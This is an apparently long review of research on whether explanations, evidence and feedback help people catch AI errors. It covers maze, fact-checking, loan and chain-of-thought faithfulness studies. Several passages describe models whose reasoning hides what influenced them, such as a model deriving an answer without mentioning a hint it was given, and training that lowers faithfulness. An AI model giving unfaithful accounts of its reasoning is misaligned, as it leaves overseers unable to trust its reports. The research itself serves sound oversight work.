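Another option is to tell people afterwards whether the advice was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' first review and found that only 10 had conditions with this feedback. When people had explanations but no feedback, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When people had both, the pair tended to do better than either alone (g = 0.3), although the 95 per cent interval ran from −0.18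 to 0.48. Feedback made no detectable difference in experiments without explanations.

Feedback could plausibly make explanations useful. People who see the outcome of each case can learn which kinds of explanation tend to go with mistakes, which they can't learn from the explanations alone. But none of the experiments randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, and Berger and colleagues say such experiments are needed. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every answer, and their participants beat both the AI alone and people alone, but they did just as well when they saw only a confidence score and no explanation. Feedback is also slow in some of the settings where oversight matters most. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

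Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini split each question into smaller ones. People answered those on which the model was unsure, and the model combined the results. This helped with some tasks, such as questions about long documents, where accuracy rose by 25 points. But overall accuracy for individual participants was 26.3 per cent, slightly below the 28.4 per cent for people working alone, and in the deception tasks it was zero. The smaller questions in those tasks were about the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and none were about whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously.

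## What kind of explanation lets a person check an answer?

Most of the explanations tested so far described how an AI had reached its advice, for instance by highlighting the words that influenced it. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, think this is why they so rarely helped people reject wrong advice. They argue that an explanation improves a single decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. In their view, it matters much less whether the explanation accurately describes the model's reasoning.

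### Why a true account may not help

Fok and Weld compare two answers that an AI explains by highlighting text. In one, the AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace. Anyone who reads that sentence can see that the answer is right. In the other, the AI says that a film review is positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. That praise may well have influenced the model's answer, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible, which a reader can't learn from the highlights.

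An account of the model's reasoning can fail to help people check an answer in two ways. The model may reach a wrong answer for a reason that sounds sensible, as it did with the film review. It may also reach a right answer for a bad reason, and a person who notices the bad reason may reject the answer. Even someone who avoids that mistake has to solve the problem from scratch, so the explanation saves no work. An obvious flaw can be a useful warning, as when a model diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung, but Fok and Weld think such cases are rare.

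An unfaithful explanation can be enough for a person to check an answer. People often solve a problem on a hunch and come up with a justification afterwards. The justification misdescribes how they got there, but if every step is sound, a listener can still use it to confirm the answer. The weights of a large linear model explain its decisions faithfully but are of no practical use for checking them. Fok and Weld limit this argument to isolated decisions. They accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what a model can do, or help developers find its faults.

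For some tasks, no explanation can let a person check the answer. A payslip can confirm the income on a loan application, but no document can show today whether the applicant will repay. Psychologists have found a similar divide in how groups make decisions. A group solving a maths puzzle may need only one member with the right answer, because that person can demonstrate it to the others, but nobody can demonstrate the answer to a question of judgement.

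### Mazes and certificates

Fok and Weld compare a checkable explanation to what computer scientists call a certificate. One well-known problem is to decide whether three colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match. A network of 30 points has 3³⁰ possible colourings, or about 206 trillion, so trying them all would take a very long time. But if someone provides a colouring that works, anyone can confirm it by looking at each link once. The colouring is a certificate because it proves that the answer is yes, no matter how that person found it. Problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that are quick to check make up a class called NP, and the colouring problem is one of the hardest in that class, the NP-complete problems.

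A maze is similar for a person. To find out whether any route leads from the entrance to the exit, someone may have to explore most of the maze. If an AI says that a route exists and highlights it, the person only has to follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. (Computers solve mazes easily, so the comparison concerns human effort and not computational difficulty.)

A highlighted route that crosses no walls proves that the exit is reachable. If the route crosses a wall, the person loses the reason to believe the AI's answer, but the answer may still be right because another route may exist. A highlighted route also can't prove that no route exists. Proving that would take a different explanation, such as an unbroken line of wall cutting off the entrance from the exit.

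A certificate is better at showing that an answer is right than at showing that it is wrong, because a failed check means the answer is wrong only if the AI always produces a valid certificate when it is right.

Fok and Weld also consider a maze with three exits, in which an AI picks the exit with the shortest route from the start. They expect that highlighting a route to the AI's chosen exit would not help much, but that highlighting the shortest route to each exit would. People could then check that the routes were valid and compare their lengths, but they would have to trust that no shorter routes existed.

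A partial explanation might be enough to let a person check an answer. Fok and Weld suggest that highlighting 90 per cent of a route would still make checking much easier. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, partial explanations reduced over-reliance among 264 people finding the shortest paths through networks and 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. But the researchers used partial explanations to make people more engaged, so the benefit may have come from the work people had to do themselves.

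### Does the evidence fit too neatly?

Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 tasks from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanations let people verify the AI's answer in five of them, including mazes, trivia questions and questions about Wikipedia articles. All five showed complementary performance, meaning that people and the AI together did better than either alone. None of the other 24 clearly did. In three of the 24, people and the AI together did better than either alone, but this also happened when people saw only recommendations and confidence scores, without explanations.

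Such a perfect split would be strong evidence if someone had judged which explanations enable verification without knowing the results. Fok and Weld don't report doing this, and they give no rule for deciding. Some of their decisions are hard to explain. They put Bansal and colleagues' logic questions among the tasks without verification, although a reader can check a short logical argument step by step. Two other tasks involved multiple-choice questions about long texts. Fok and Weld decided that written arguments didn't enable verification in one, but that conversations with a language model did in the other.

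The table also leaves out some relevant results. It lists feature importance for Buçinca and colleagues' food experiment but not the similar plates with known fat content, which led people to catch more errors. Fok and Weld mention two studies in which explanations improved decisions by revealing a model's mistakes, but the table includes only one.

If an experiment's outcome influenced whether its explanations counted as verifiable, the table was bound to support the theory. A fairer test would measure how easily people can check an explanation before measuring whether it improves their decisions. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) adopts part of this approach by treating error verifiability as a separate quality of language models.

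### Making the check easier or harder

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) came closer to a fair test by varying how much work it took to check an explanation. They think people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. If checking an explanation takes about as much work as doing the task, people have little reason to check it.

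In the first experiment, 340 people had to decide which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Half of the participants saw only its suggestion, and half also saw a highlighted path to the exit. The mazes were small (10 × 10 squares), medium (25 × 25) or large (50 × 50).

A second experiment added 170 people who saw written directions, such as "left, up, right", instead of the highlighted path. The directions contained the same information but were much harder to follow. In another experiment, 114 people earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each large maze they got right. The table gives the estimated reduction in over-reliance. Positive numbers mean that people accepted fewer wrong exits.

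| Comparison | Estimated reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path or none, small mazes | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Highlighted path or none, medium mazes | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Highlighted path or none, large mazes | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Highlighted path or directions, medium mazes | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Highlighted path or directions, large mazes | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
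| 50 cents or 1 cent, large mazes | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

If the estimates are in log-odds, as they appear to be, the odds of accepting a wrong exit in a large maze were nearly six times as high without the path as with it. The path made no clear difference in small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves, or in medium ones, where the researchers had expected it to help. Written directions were no better than no explanation.

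The comparison between paths and directions is the best evidence here for Fok and Weld's theory. Both explanations described the same route, so they were equally faithful, but only the one that was easy to check reduced over-reliance.

The researchers also tried to make errors impossible to miss by colouring the path blue after it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version never accepted a wrong exit. But any program that can detect when a path crosses a wall could reject the answer without a person looking at it.

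These mazes lacked the one-way problem described above. The researchers drew a valid path whenever the AI was right and a path through a wall whenever it was wrong, so a broken path always meant a wrong answer. People could learn this during practice, when they found out whether each answer was correct. With a real model, a flawed explanation doesn't guarantee a wrong answer. The experiment also had no group that did the test mazes without the AI. The claim that people and the AI together beat either alone therefore relies on a comparison with different groups, the unaided people in pilot studies, who scored 83.5 per cent.

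Before the maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues tried questions about Wikipedia text with the answer highlighted in the passage, much like the Einstein example. They saw no large effect, stopped early and didn't report the figures. Many participants said they had skimmed or searched the text, even when it was five paragraphs long. If finding the answer takes only a few seconds, a highlight that proves it saves very little work. An explanation therefore has to be much easier to check than the task is to do.

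### Passages, explanations and arguments for both sides

Checking a fact usually takes more judgement than tracing a path. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people, in five groups of 16, to decide whether claims were true. Each person saw 20 claims, which other people had written to be deceptive. One group saw only the claim. With each claim, the other four groups also saw either ten Wikipedia passages, a ChatGPT explanation, both, or two ChatGPT explanations arguing for opposite answers.

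ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, based its explanations on the same ten passages and gave the right answer for 78 per cent of the claims. The table shows how often people were right.

| What people saw | ChatGPT's explanation right | ChatGPT's explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
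| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall, people were right 74 per cent of the time with the explanation, 73 per cent with the passages and 59 per cent with no help. They took one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the passages. But when the explanation was wrong, people who saw it did worse than chance. These figures give a d′, which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, of 0.91 for the passages and 0.74 for the explanation.

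Showing people arguments for both sides reduced over-reliance but made them less accurate when the ordinary explanation was right (p = 0.008). ChatGPT could argue convincingly for false claims by inventing details. It repeated the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins when arguing for it, but correctly ranked him fifth when arguing against it. A reader who saw only those two arguments could not tell which ranking was right.

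Adding the passages to the explanation didn't clearly solve this problem, even though people who saw both took 2.7 minutes per claim and had apparently read the passages. When ChatGPT was wrong, they were right 43 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for people who saw the passages alone. That difference could be chance, since each person saw only four or five claims with wrong explanations.

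The passages contained all the necessary evidence for only 81.5 per cent of the claims. ChatGPT was right about 80.4 per cent of those claims but only 67.6 per cent of the rest, so people lacked evidence they needed more often when ChatGPT was wrong than when it was right.

Some people caught errors when they saw only an explanation, with no outside evidence. When they correctly rejected the explanation, 40.7 per cent of the reasons they gave were that it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT called a claim false and then listed facts that supported it. Readers will probably catch fewer errors this way as models make fewer obvious mistakes.

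More recent work also favours evidence over explanations. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three ways of checking an AI's answers about a document: reading the whole document, passages from it, or a language model's explanation. Passages and explanations both saved time, but explanations made people rely on the answers more and notice fewer wrong ones. Passages were a good compromise for simple questions, but reading the whole document might be more accurate for complex ones.

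*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) describes the fact-checking experiment from Sun's thesis, in which 208 people could click to reveal two pieces of evidence for each claim. People used the evidence less when they also had a written explanation, but turned to it when the explanation seemed weak. According to Sun, the explanations did not increase over-reliance, and participants often used the evidence to spot explanations that were persuasive but misleading.

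This is more encouraging than Si and colleagues' result, possibly because two pieces of evidence are easier to check than ten passages. The tasks also differed, since people in the newer experiment chose between using the AI's verdict and asking for more research. Evidence can help only if people look at it, and Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which participants clicked on source links only 22 to 28 per cent of the time.

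### Which parts of a fact-check help?

A typical AI fact-check contains search results, quotations, reasoning, a verdict and perhaps a confidence score. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested different combinations of these at Google DeepMind. They used 1,918 sentences from replies that Google's chatbot Gemini wrote in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and their majority verdict served as the ground truth.

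The researchers trained an AI to check the sentences. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, copied relevant quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. They used the share of valid runs that agreed with this verdict as its confidence score.

The AI was right on 87.7 per cent of the sentences, while individual people working without it were right on 75.1 per cent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, it was right only 60.5 per cent of the time, while majority votes by unaided people were right 71.3 per cent of the time. These were the sentences where human judgement could help, and where the AI's reasoning was most likely to mislead.

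The main experiment had ten conditions, with an average of 72 people in each and nobody in more than one. One group had no help from the AI but could search the web. A second saw the AI's search results, and a third saw those results with the quotations the AI had selected. Six groups saw various combinations of reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores. The last saw two full fact-checks supporting opposite verdicts, as in a debate.

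The table shows the accuracy of individual people on the 280 difficult sentences in three of these conditions. The figure of 45 per cent is an estimate from the other numbers in its row.

| What people saw | All 280 | AI right | AI wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% | 0.85 |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% | 1.18 |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% | 0.95 |

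Search results with quotations were the only display that significantly improved overall accuracy (p = 0.023). They helped when the AI was right (p = 0.009) and made no significant difference when it was wrong. Participants in this group never saw the AI's verdict, so they could not copy it.

Adding both reasoning and verdicts helped people most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. Verdicts with confidence scores but no reasoning also made people less accurate when the AI was wrong (p = 0.042). Accuracy in those cases was also somewhat lower with verdicts alone or reasoning alone, but the differences were not statistically clear.

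Search results without selected quotations made no difference, which suggests that having the AI pick out the relevant text helped people. The debate made no significant difference either, whether the AI's own verdict was right or wrong. It had twice as much text as the next longest display, and the researchers suspect people may have ignored it.

The quotations mostly helped with sentences that the AI had judged correctly. When the AI was wrong, people who saw the quotations were only 2.5 points more accurate than people without help, a difference that could easily be chance. But the AI may sometimes have found the right evidence and misread it, and then the quotations could still help someone reach the right answer.

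Financial incentives helped less here than in the maze experiments. The researchers offered some participants a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80 per cent of their answers right. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts were still significantly less accurate than unaided people when the AI was wrong. A person with enough motivation can find where a path crosses a wall, but may still miss a flaw in a plausible argument.

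### Sending people the difficult cases

Jain and colleagues also tried dividing the work, with the AI judging the sentences it was confident about and people judging the other 280. When people had no AI help, accuracy across all 1,918 sentences rose from 87.7 to 89.3 per cent (p = 0.012). When they had search results and quotations, it reached 91.3 per cent.

The second result came from a new experiment that combined several people's answers by majority vote. With the quotations, the majority vote was correct on 84.5 per cent of the difficult sentences, 24 percentage points better than the AI. The difficult sentences made up 14.6 per cent of the total, so replacing the AI's answers on them raised overall accuracy by about 3.5 points.

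Some of the gain may have come from practice. People from the earlier experiments could take part in the new one, whereas the 89.3 per cent came from the first round, before anyone had practised. The researchers also chose the confidence threshold of 0.62 using the same sentences on which they measured the improvement, so the result may look slightly better than it would on new sentences.

A later round supports the idea that practice mattered. Individuals without AI help judged 74.1 per cent of the difficult sentences correctly, up from 67.3 per cent. With majority votes on the difficult sentences, accuracy across all sentences was 90.3 per cent without AI help and 90.5 per cent with search results and quotations. Sending people the difficult sentences still worked, but the quotations no longer added anything noticeable.

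The fullest display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores, now made people less accurate. Those who saw it were right about 70.0 per cent of the difficult sentences, compared with 74.1 per cent for unaided people (p = 0.004). Vasconcelos and colleagues' theory could explain why the quotations stopped helping. As people get better at finding evidence themselves, being given it saves them less work. An organisation that employs experienced fact-checkers could therefore choose the wrong display if it tested the options on beginners.

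### What a checkable explanation leaves out

A quotation from a food database can settle whether strawberries are a good source of vitamin C, but a reader can't use it to predict whether the model will be right about raspberries or what it will do when two sources disagree. Like the payslip in the loan example, the quotation is evidence about f, the correct answer, but not about g, which determines how the model answers other questions.

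By checking many answers against the truth, a person may still learn that a model often gets dates wrong, or that it is less reliable when its confidence is low. But an overseer who needs to predict a new model's behaviour may not have time to check that many answers.

Some explanations could both expose a model's mistakes and make it predictable. If a real maze-solving program showed the path it had followed, people could check its answer and might also notice that it tended to cut through corners. They could then predict where it would go wrong next. Vasconcelos and colleagues couldn't test this because they had drawn the paths themselves, so there was no program to predict. Si and colleagues and Jain and colleagues used real models but didn't ask people to predict the models' answers to new questions. These experiments therefore can't show whether people are worse at predicting a model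 from checkable explanations than from explanations of its reasoning.

The experiments suggest that showing both kinds of information at once can make checking worse. In Jain and colleagues' main experiment, people who saw reasoning and verdicts alongside the quotations caught fewer of the AI's errors than people who saw only the search results and quotations. An organisation could instead have people check each answer against quotations and study the model's reasoning separately, when no decision depends on it, though none of these experiments tested that arrangement.

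## When does knowing how a model behaves help people find its errors?

Knowing where the model tends to fail would have helped the clerk in the loan example find its errors, although knowing its rule did not. Suppose that 20 of the 100 applicants are self-employed and that they account for 12 of the model's 20 errors. A clerk who marks those 20 decisions as suspect finds 12 errors, while marking 20 at random finds four on average. People can learn where a model tends to fail by working with it or from developers who have tested it. An explanation can also help them learn this by showing that the model follows a bad rule.

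### Learning a model's errors from experience

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested whether people can learn a model's errors from experience. Workers on Mechanical Turk played a game in which they decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective. A simulated AI called Marvin recommended an answer for each one. Accepting the recommendation earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and cost 16 cents if Marvin was wrong. Workers could instead press a "compute" button, which gave the right answer but paid nothing, so accepting paid off on average only if Marvin was more than 80 per cent likely to be right.

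The researchers chose at random what made an object defective, so that workers could learn which kinds of objects Marvin got wrong but not how to spot defects themselves. In the simplest version, Marvin erred on every object with two particular properties, such as small circles, and on no others. Feedback after each round let workers improve. One worker learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. After about 45 rounds, the worker had worked out that colour didn't matter and mostly stopped making mistakes.

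Workers earned less when Marvin erred on two kinds of object, such as red squares and small circles, than when it erred on one. They also tended to earn less when the objects had more visible features. In the three conditions where Marvin was wrong about 70, 85 or 100 per cent of the objects that fitted the pattern and never wrong about the others, the share of workers who made the best choice rose over time to 100 per cent. In a fourth condition, Marvin was wrong about 85 per cent of the objects that fitted the pattern and 15 per cent of the rest, and the share stayed close to 50 per cent.

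The payoffs may partly explain that failure. In the fourth condition, accepting advice about an object outside the pattern earned an average of one cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), compared with four cents in the other conditions, so workers who had found the pattern had little to gain from using it. Each condition had only 25 workers, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter as likely spam, which may have excluded people who tried but never found the pattern.

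Marvin gave no explanations. People learned z, the pattern of errors, directly from feedback, without knowing how Marvin decided or what made an object defective. Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers consider a slightly less accurate model if its errors are simpler and more consistent. They also warn that a more accurate update can make people's decisions worse if it introduces errors where users had learned to trust the old version.

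### Telling people where a model fails

Feedback is often too slow for people to learn this way. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers instead tell users how an AI performs on particular groups of cases. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, use two numbers to decide which groups are worth teaching people about:

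coverage = errors in the group / all the model's errors

error ratio = errors in the group / correct answers in the group

For the self-employed applicants, coverage is 12/20, or 60 per cent, and the error ratio is 12/8, or 1.5. When there are only two possible answers, reversing every decision in a group raises accuracy only if the error ratio is above 1. Reversing the decisions for this group would raise the model's accuracy from 80 to 84 per cent, so even a clerk who knew nothing about lending could use the pattern. Stringham and colleagues set their threshold at 0.5, where the model is wrong one time in three. Between 0.5 and 1, the warning helps only people who have a better way to get the answer, such as their own knowledge or Marvin's compute button.

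Mozannar and colleagues taught people where GPT-3.5 tended to go wrong on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, but this didn't make people's answers more accurate. One possible reason is that someone who knows the AI is weak at statistics may also be weak at statistics, and so unable to correct its mistakes.

Stringham and colleagues repeated the experiment but asked 20 people only whether they would use the AI for each question. After the teaching, 18 of the 20 were better at predicting when it would fail (p = 0.0009). They answered the same questions both times and there was no untaught group, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Their accuracy rose from 13 to 87 per cent on questions about global facts, but fell from 64 to 12 per cent on questions about moral scenarios. The researchers think people matched the moral scenarios to descriptions that didn't clearly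 apply.

### A wolf detector that looked for snow

Developers usually have the correct answers to their test cases, so they don't need an explanation to find errors there. They use explanations to look for bad rules that will cause errors on other cases. Developers can recognise a bad rule because they know the task, which is consistent with Chen and colleagues' theorems. Often the rule relies on a spurious cue, a feature that correlates with an answer in the training data but has no real connection to it.

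In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a flawed model to tell wolves from huskies. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so the model learned to label photographs with snow as wolves. The researchers then showed 27 graduate students ten new photographs with the model's labels. Eight labels were correct, but a husky in snow was labeled a wolf, and a wolf without snow was labeled a husky.

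At first, 10 of the 27 students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After they saw the same photographs with LIME highlighting the parts that had influenced each answer, only three trusted the model and 25 mentioned snow.

The students had all taken a graduate course in machine learning, and the model's two mistakes were already a clue that snow was the problem. No students looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, so some might have found the problem without them. The students also never judged a good model, so the experiment does not rule out that explanations made them more suspicious of any model. However, their answers about snow suggest that most had understood what was wrong with this one.

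Another experiment in the same paper did include a better model. Two models sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. One had learned from cues such as authors' names and message headers. It scored 94.0 per cent on posts from the same collection but 57.3 per cent on web pages from elsewhere. The researchers had removed many of these cues from the other model's training data, and it scored 88.6 and 69.0 per cent. An ordinary accuracy test would therefore have ranked the worse model higher. Mechanical Turk workers who saw explanations from both models were good at picking the better one. They had no training in machine learning, but they knew enough about religion to see that a message header was irrelevant.

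### Cues that nobody suspects

In both of those experiments, people could see the cue and had a good chance of thinking of it themselves. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) found that an explanation can show a spurious cue without leading people to reject the model. They trained a model on images of birds against the sky and dogs against a bamboo forest. The model learned to recognise the backgrounds, and heatmaps from the methods they tested correctly highlighted those backgrounds.

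The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling models that identify animals. People saw dog photographs, a model's answers and one of three kinds of heatmap, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. Across the three kinds of heatmap, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model, and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on a spurious cue. Most people noticed that the second model's heatmaps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, yet some still recommended it. Participants were firmer in rejecting models that made obvious mistakes, mainly because of the wrong answers. Everyone saw a heatmap, so the experiment can't show how much heatmaps helped. Adebayo and colleagues also point out that people might rely more on explanations when they know less about the subject than they do about dog breeds.

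*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested how suspecting a spurious cue beforehand affects people's ratings of a model. The researchers randomly divided 200 people into two groups and warned one about possible spurious cues. People again rated dog-breed models from 1 to 5. Some saw SmoothGrad heatmaps. Some saw TCAV, which measures how much an answer depends on a concept the user chooses, such as stripes. Others saw the training images that had most influenced the answer, or no explanation. The table gives the median ratings.

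| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Among people who were not warned, those who saw explanations rated the faulty model one point lower than those who saw none. So the explanations raised some doubt, but only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the model.

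The researchers' tests on X-rays help explain why it matters whether the user already suspects a particular error. They added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of children before puberty, and a model learned to treat the tag as a sign of that age group. Heatmaps could highlight the tag only on X-rays that had one. Someone who suspects tags can look for tagged X-rays, but if only one X-ray in 50 has a tag, someone who picks ten at random has an 18 per cent chance of seeing any. In the husky experiment, by contrast, about half of the ten photographs contained snow. TCAV depends even more on suspicion than heatmaps do, because the user has to choose which concept to test.

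When the cue was a blurred background, none of the methods tested on it revealed it reliably, even when the researchers were looking for it. A heatmap can show that the background mattered, but not whether the blur or something else in the background was responsible. Heatmaps also tended to highlight the hospital tag for models that ignored it, so a developer looking for a tag problem could wrongly conclude that a sound model had one.

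A more direct test is to add the tag to X-rays that lack it and see whether the answers change. The researchers used this test to decide which models to call faulty. Adding the cue produced the associated answer more than 85 per cent of the time in faulty models and less than 10 per cent of the time in sound ones. People running the test have to guess what to change, but they don't need an explanation of the model.

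*Post hoc Explanations* may underestimate what explanations contain. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure whether explanations reveal unknown cues, and argues that some may do so effectively. But people may not act on a cue even when an explanation shows it, as the 2020 experiment found.

### Does faithful reasoning go with right answers?

A language model's chain of thought might also reveal a bad rule, but only if the reasoning is faithful. If models reasoned unfaithfully mainly when they were wrong, a test of faithfulness would also help people find errors. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether this happens, mostly because they define faithfulness differently.

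One of them relies on human labels from *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Two experts read more than 1,000 chains of thought that four models had written about logic, maths, biology and factual questions. Going by signs in the text, they labelled a chain unfaithful if it seemed to justify an answer chosen in advance, or if its steps didn't really connect to the question or the answer. The most common sign was a skipped step.

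Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, analysed 1,303 of these labels.

| Model's answer | Faithful | Unfaithful | Share unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 682 | 107 | 14% |
| Wrong | 281 | 233 | 45% |

So even a perfect detector of this kind of unfaithfulness would miss more than half of the wrong answers. Shen and colleagues give different counts in their own paper, with unfaithful reasoning in 23 per cent of right answers and 52 per cent of wrong ones, but the gap is similar. Angdembay and colleagues acknowledge that the experts could probably see which answers were right. This may have influenced the experts' labels.

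Angdembay and colleagues then tested automatic ways of detecting unfaithful reasoning. They scored each method by the probability that it would rate a random unfaithful chain of reasoning as more suspicious than a random faithful one, so guessing scores 0.5. A method that used only whether the answer was wrong scored 0.70, and none of the formulas they tested scored higher. GPT-4o-mini, which read and rated each chain, scored 0.78 overall, with 0.83 on right answers and 0.68 on wrong ones. On wrong answers, none of the formulas did detectably better than guessing.

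One standard formula deletes steps from a model's reasoning and measures how much the probability of its answer changes, on the assumption that the answer should depend on faithful reasoning. The formula scored 0.35, which indicates a relationship opposite to the expected one. The researchers suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can fill in a missing step, so its answer barely changes.

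The methods that Angdembay and colleagues tested were worst at distinguishing faithful from unfaithful explanations when the model's answer was wrong. This is also a problem for predicting models, because a faithful explanation of a mistake can show an overseer how the model will go wrong next time, while an unfaithful one may mislead them.

Angdembay and colleagues also give an example of Fok and Weld's point that unfaithful reasoning can support a right answer. Llama-3.1-8B answered E to a maths problem. When the researchers hinted that the answer was B, which was correct, the model wrote a coherent derivation of B without mentioning the hint.

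Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, define unfaithfulness without asking people to judge the text. They use a language model to identify which earlier steps each step logically follows from. They then measure how much the model's prediction of a step depends on those supporting steps (D₂), and how much it depends on the other earlier steps (D₁):

unfaithfulness = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

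Suppose a model writes that 12 × 15 = 170, then adds 10 and answers 180. If it relied on the first line to write the second, its reasoning is faithful by this measure, but the answer is wrong.

Liu and colleagues found no consistent link between their unfaithfulness score and correctness. They took the probability that a wrong answer had a higher score than a right one, and subtracted the probability of the reverse. For Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, the results on three sets of problems were 0.19, 0.15 and −0.18 for the whole chain, and −0.12, −0.12 and 0.25 for the final answer. The human labels in the table above would give 0.32 on this scale. Models did tend to be less certain about final answers with higher unfaithfulness scores, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.80 across models and problem sets.

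The two results are compatible. The experts counted skipped steps and broken connections as unfaithful, and these are also flaws in an argument, so we would expect them more often with wrong answers. Liu and colleagues' measure concerns what influenced the model, whether or not its argument was sound. Looking for gaps in the reasoning partly checks the argument, so it can help an overseer judge whether the answer is right. Looking for hidden influences helps much less with that. Training can also make a model's reasoning less faithful without making its answers less accurate. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a study in which rewarding only correct answers had this effect, lowering faithfulness by 10 to 14 points.

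### When prediction turns into error detection

Suppose the loan model misjudges self-employed applicants because it estimates annual income from a single month. An explanation that showed this calculation would alert an officer who knows how much such incomes vary to the error. The officer could then also predict mistakes about seasonal workers before the model had assessed any.

An explanation that only highlighted "income" wouldn't help, because a lender should consider income. The explanation has to show what causes the failure, which here is the use of a single month of income. The officer also has to know the task, because someone who thought one month was enough would see nothing wrong.

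The errors must also be systematic, and they may become less so as models improve. Using a set of school maths problems, Stringham and colleagues looked for topics on which a model was wrong at least a third of the time. They found five for GPT-3.5, which accounted for 37.6 per cent of its errors. For GPT-4o, released in 2024, they found only one, which accounted for 11.2 per cent. But they grouped the problems by curriculum topic, so GPT-4o's other errors may have followed a pattern that doesn't match those topics.

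## What happens when explanations are trained to make a model predictable?

Developers have a reason to want explanations that make a model's behaviour easier to predict. A loan officer who knows that a model misreads self-employed applicants, for example, can watch for those errors. In 2026, several research groups scored language models' explanations by how well they helped an observer predict the model's answers, and some trained models to score higher. The training got models to report some bad reasons that they had previously left out of their reasoning. But because the score depends only on how well the observer predicts the answers, an accurate explanation scores the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

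### How much explanations help before training

Mayne and colleagues measured normalised gain, the share of the possible improvement in prediction that an explanation delivers. They turned seven public datasets into yes-or-no questions on subjects such as heart disease, income and whom a driverless car should spare, and built 7,000 test pairs by matching each case with a similar one, usually a real case that differed in at most two features. A model answered the first case in each pair and explained its answer. Five language models then predicted its answer to the second case, with and without the explanation.

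The gains of 11 to 37 per cent across 18 models correspond to rises of only 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points in the simulators' accuracy, because they were often right without any explanation. The average gain was 43 per cent for questions about diabetes but 6 per cent for the driverless-car dilemmas.

A sensible explanation might help a simulator no matter which model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. Gains fell slightly in all five families, including from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent for GPT-5 models and from 35.0 to 33.2 per cent for Google's Gemma 3 models. The researchers infer that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the replacement explanations still provided between 88 and 95 per cent of the benefit, so another capable model could have supplied most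 of what helped the simulators.

Explanations that misled all five simulators were more common among the smallest models (13 to 15 per cent) than among the proprietary ones (6 to 9 per cent). Some predictions were wrong only because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, a simulator given the model's most likely answer to every question would have reached a gain of 78 per cent, compared with 36 per cent with the explanations. Explanations could therefore still improve a lot, and Mayne and colleagues suggest using their measure as a training incentive.

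### Counterfactual Simulation Training

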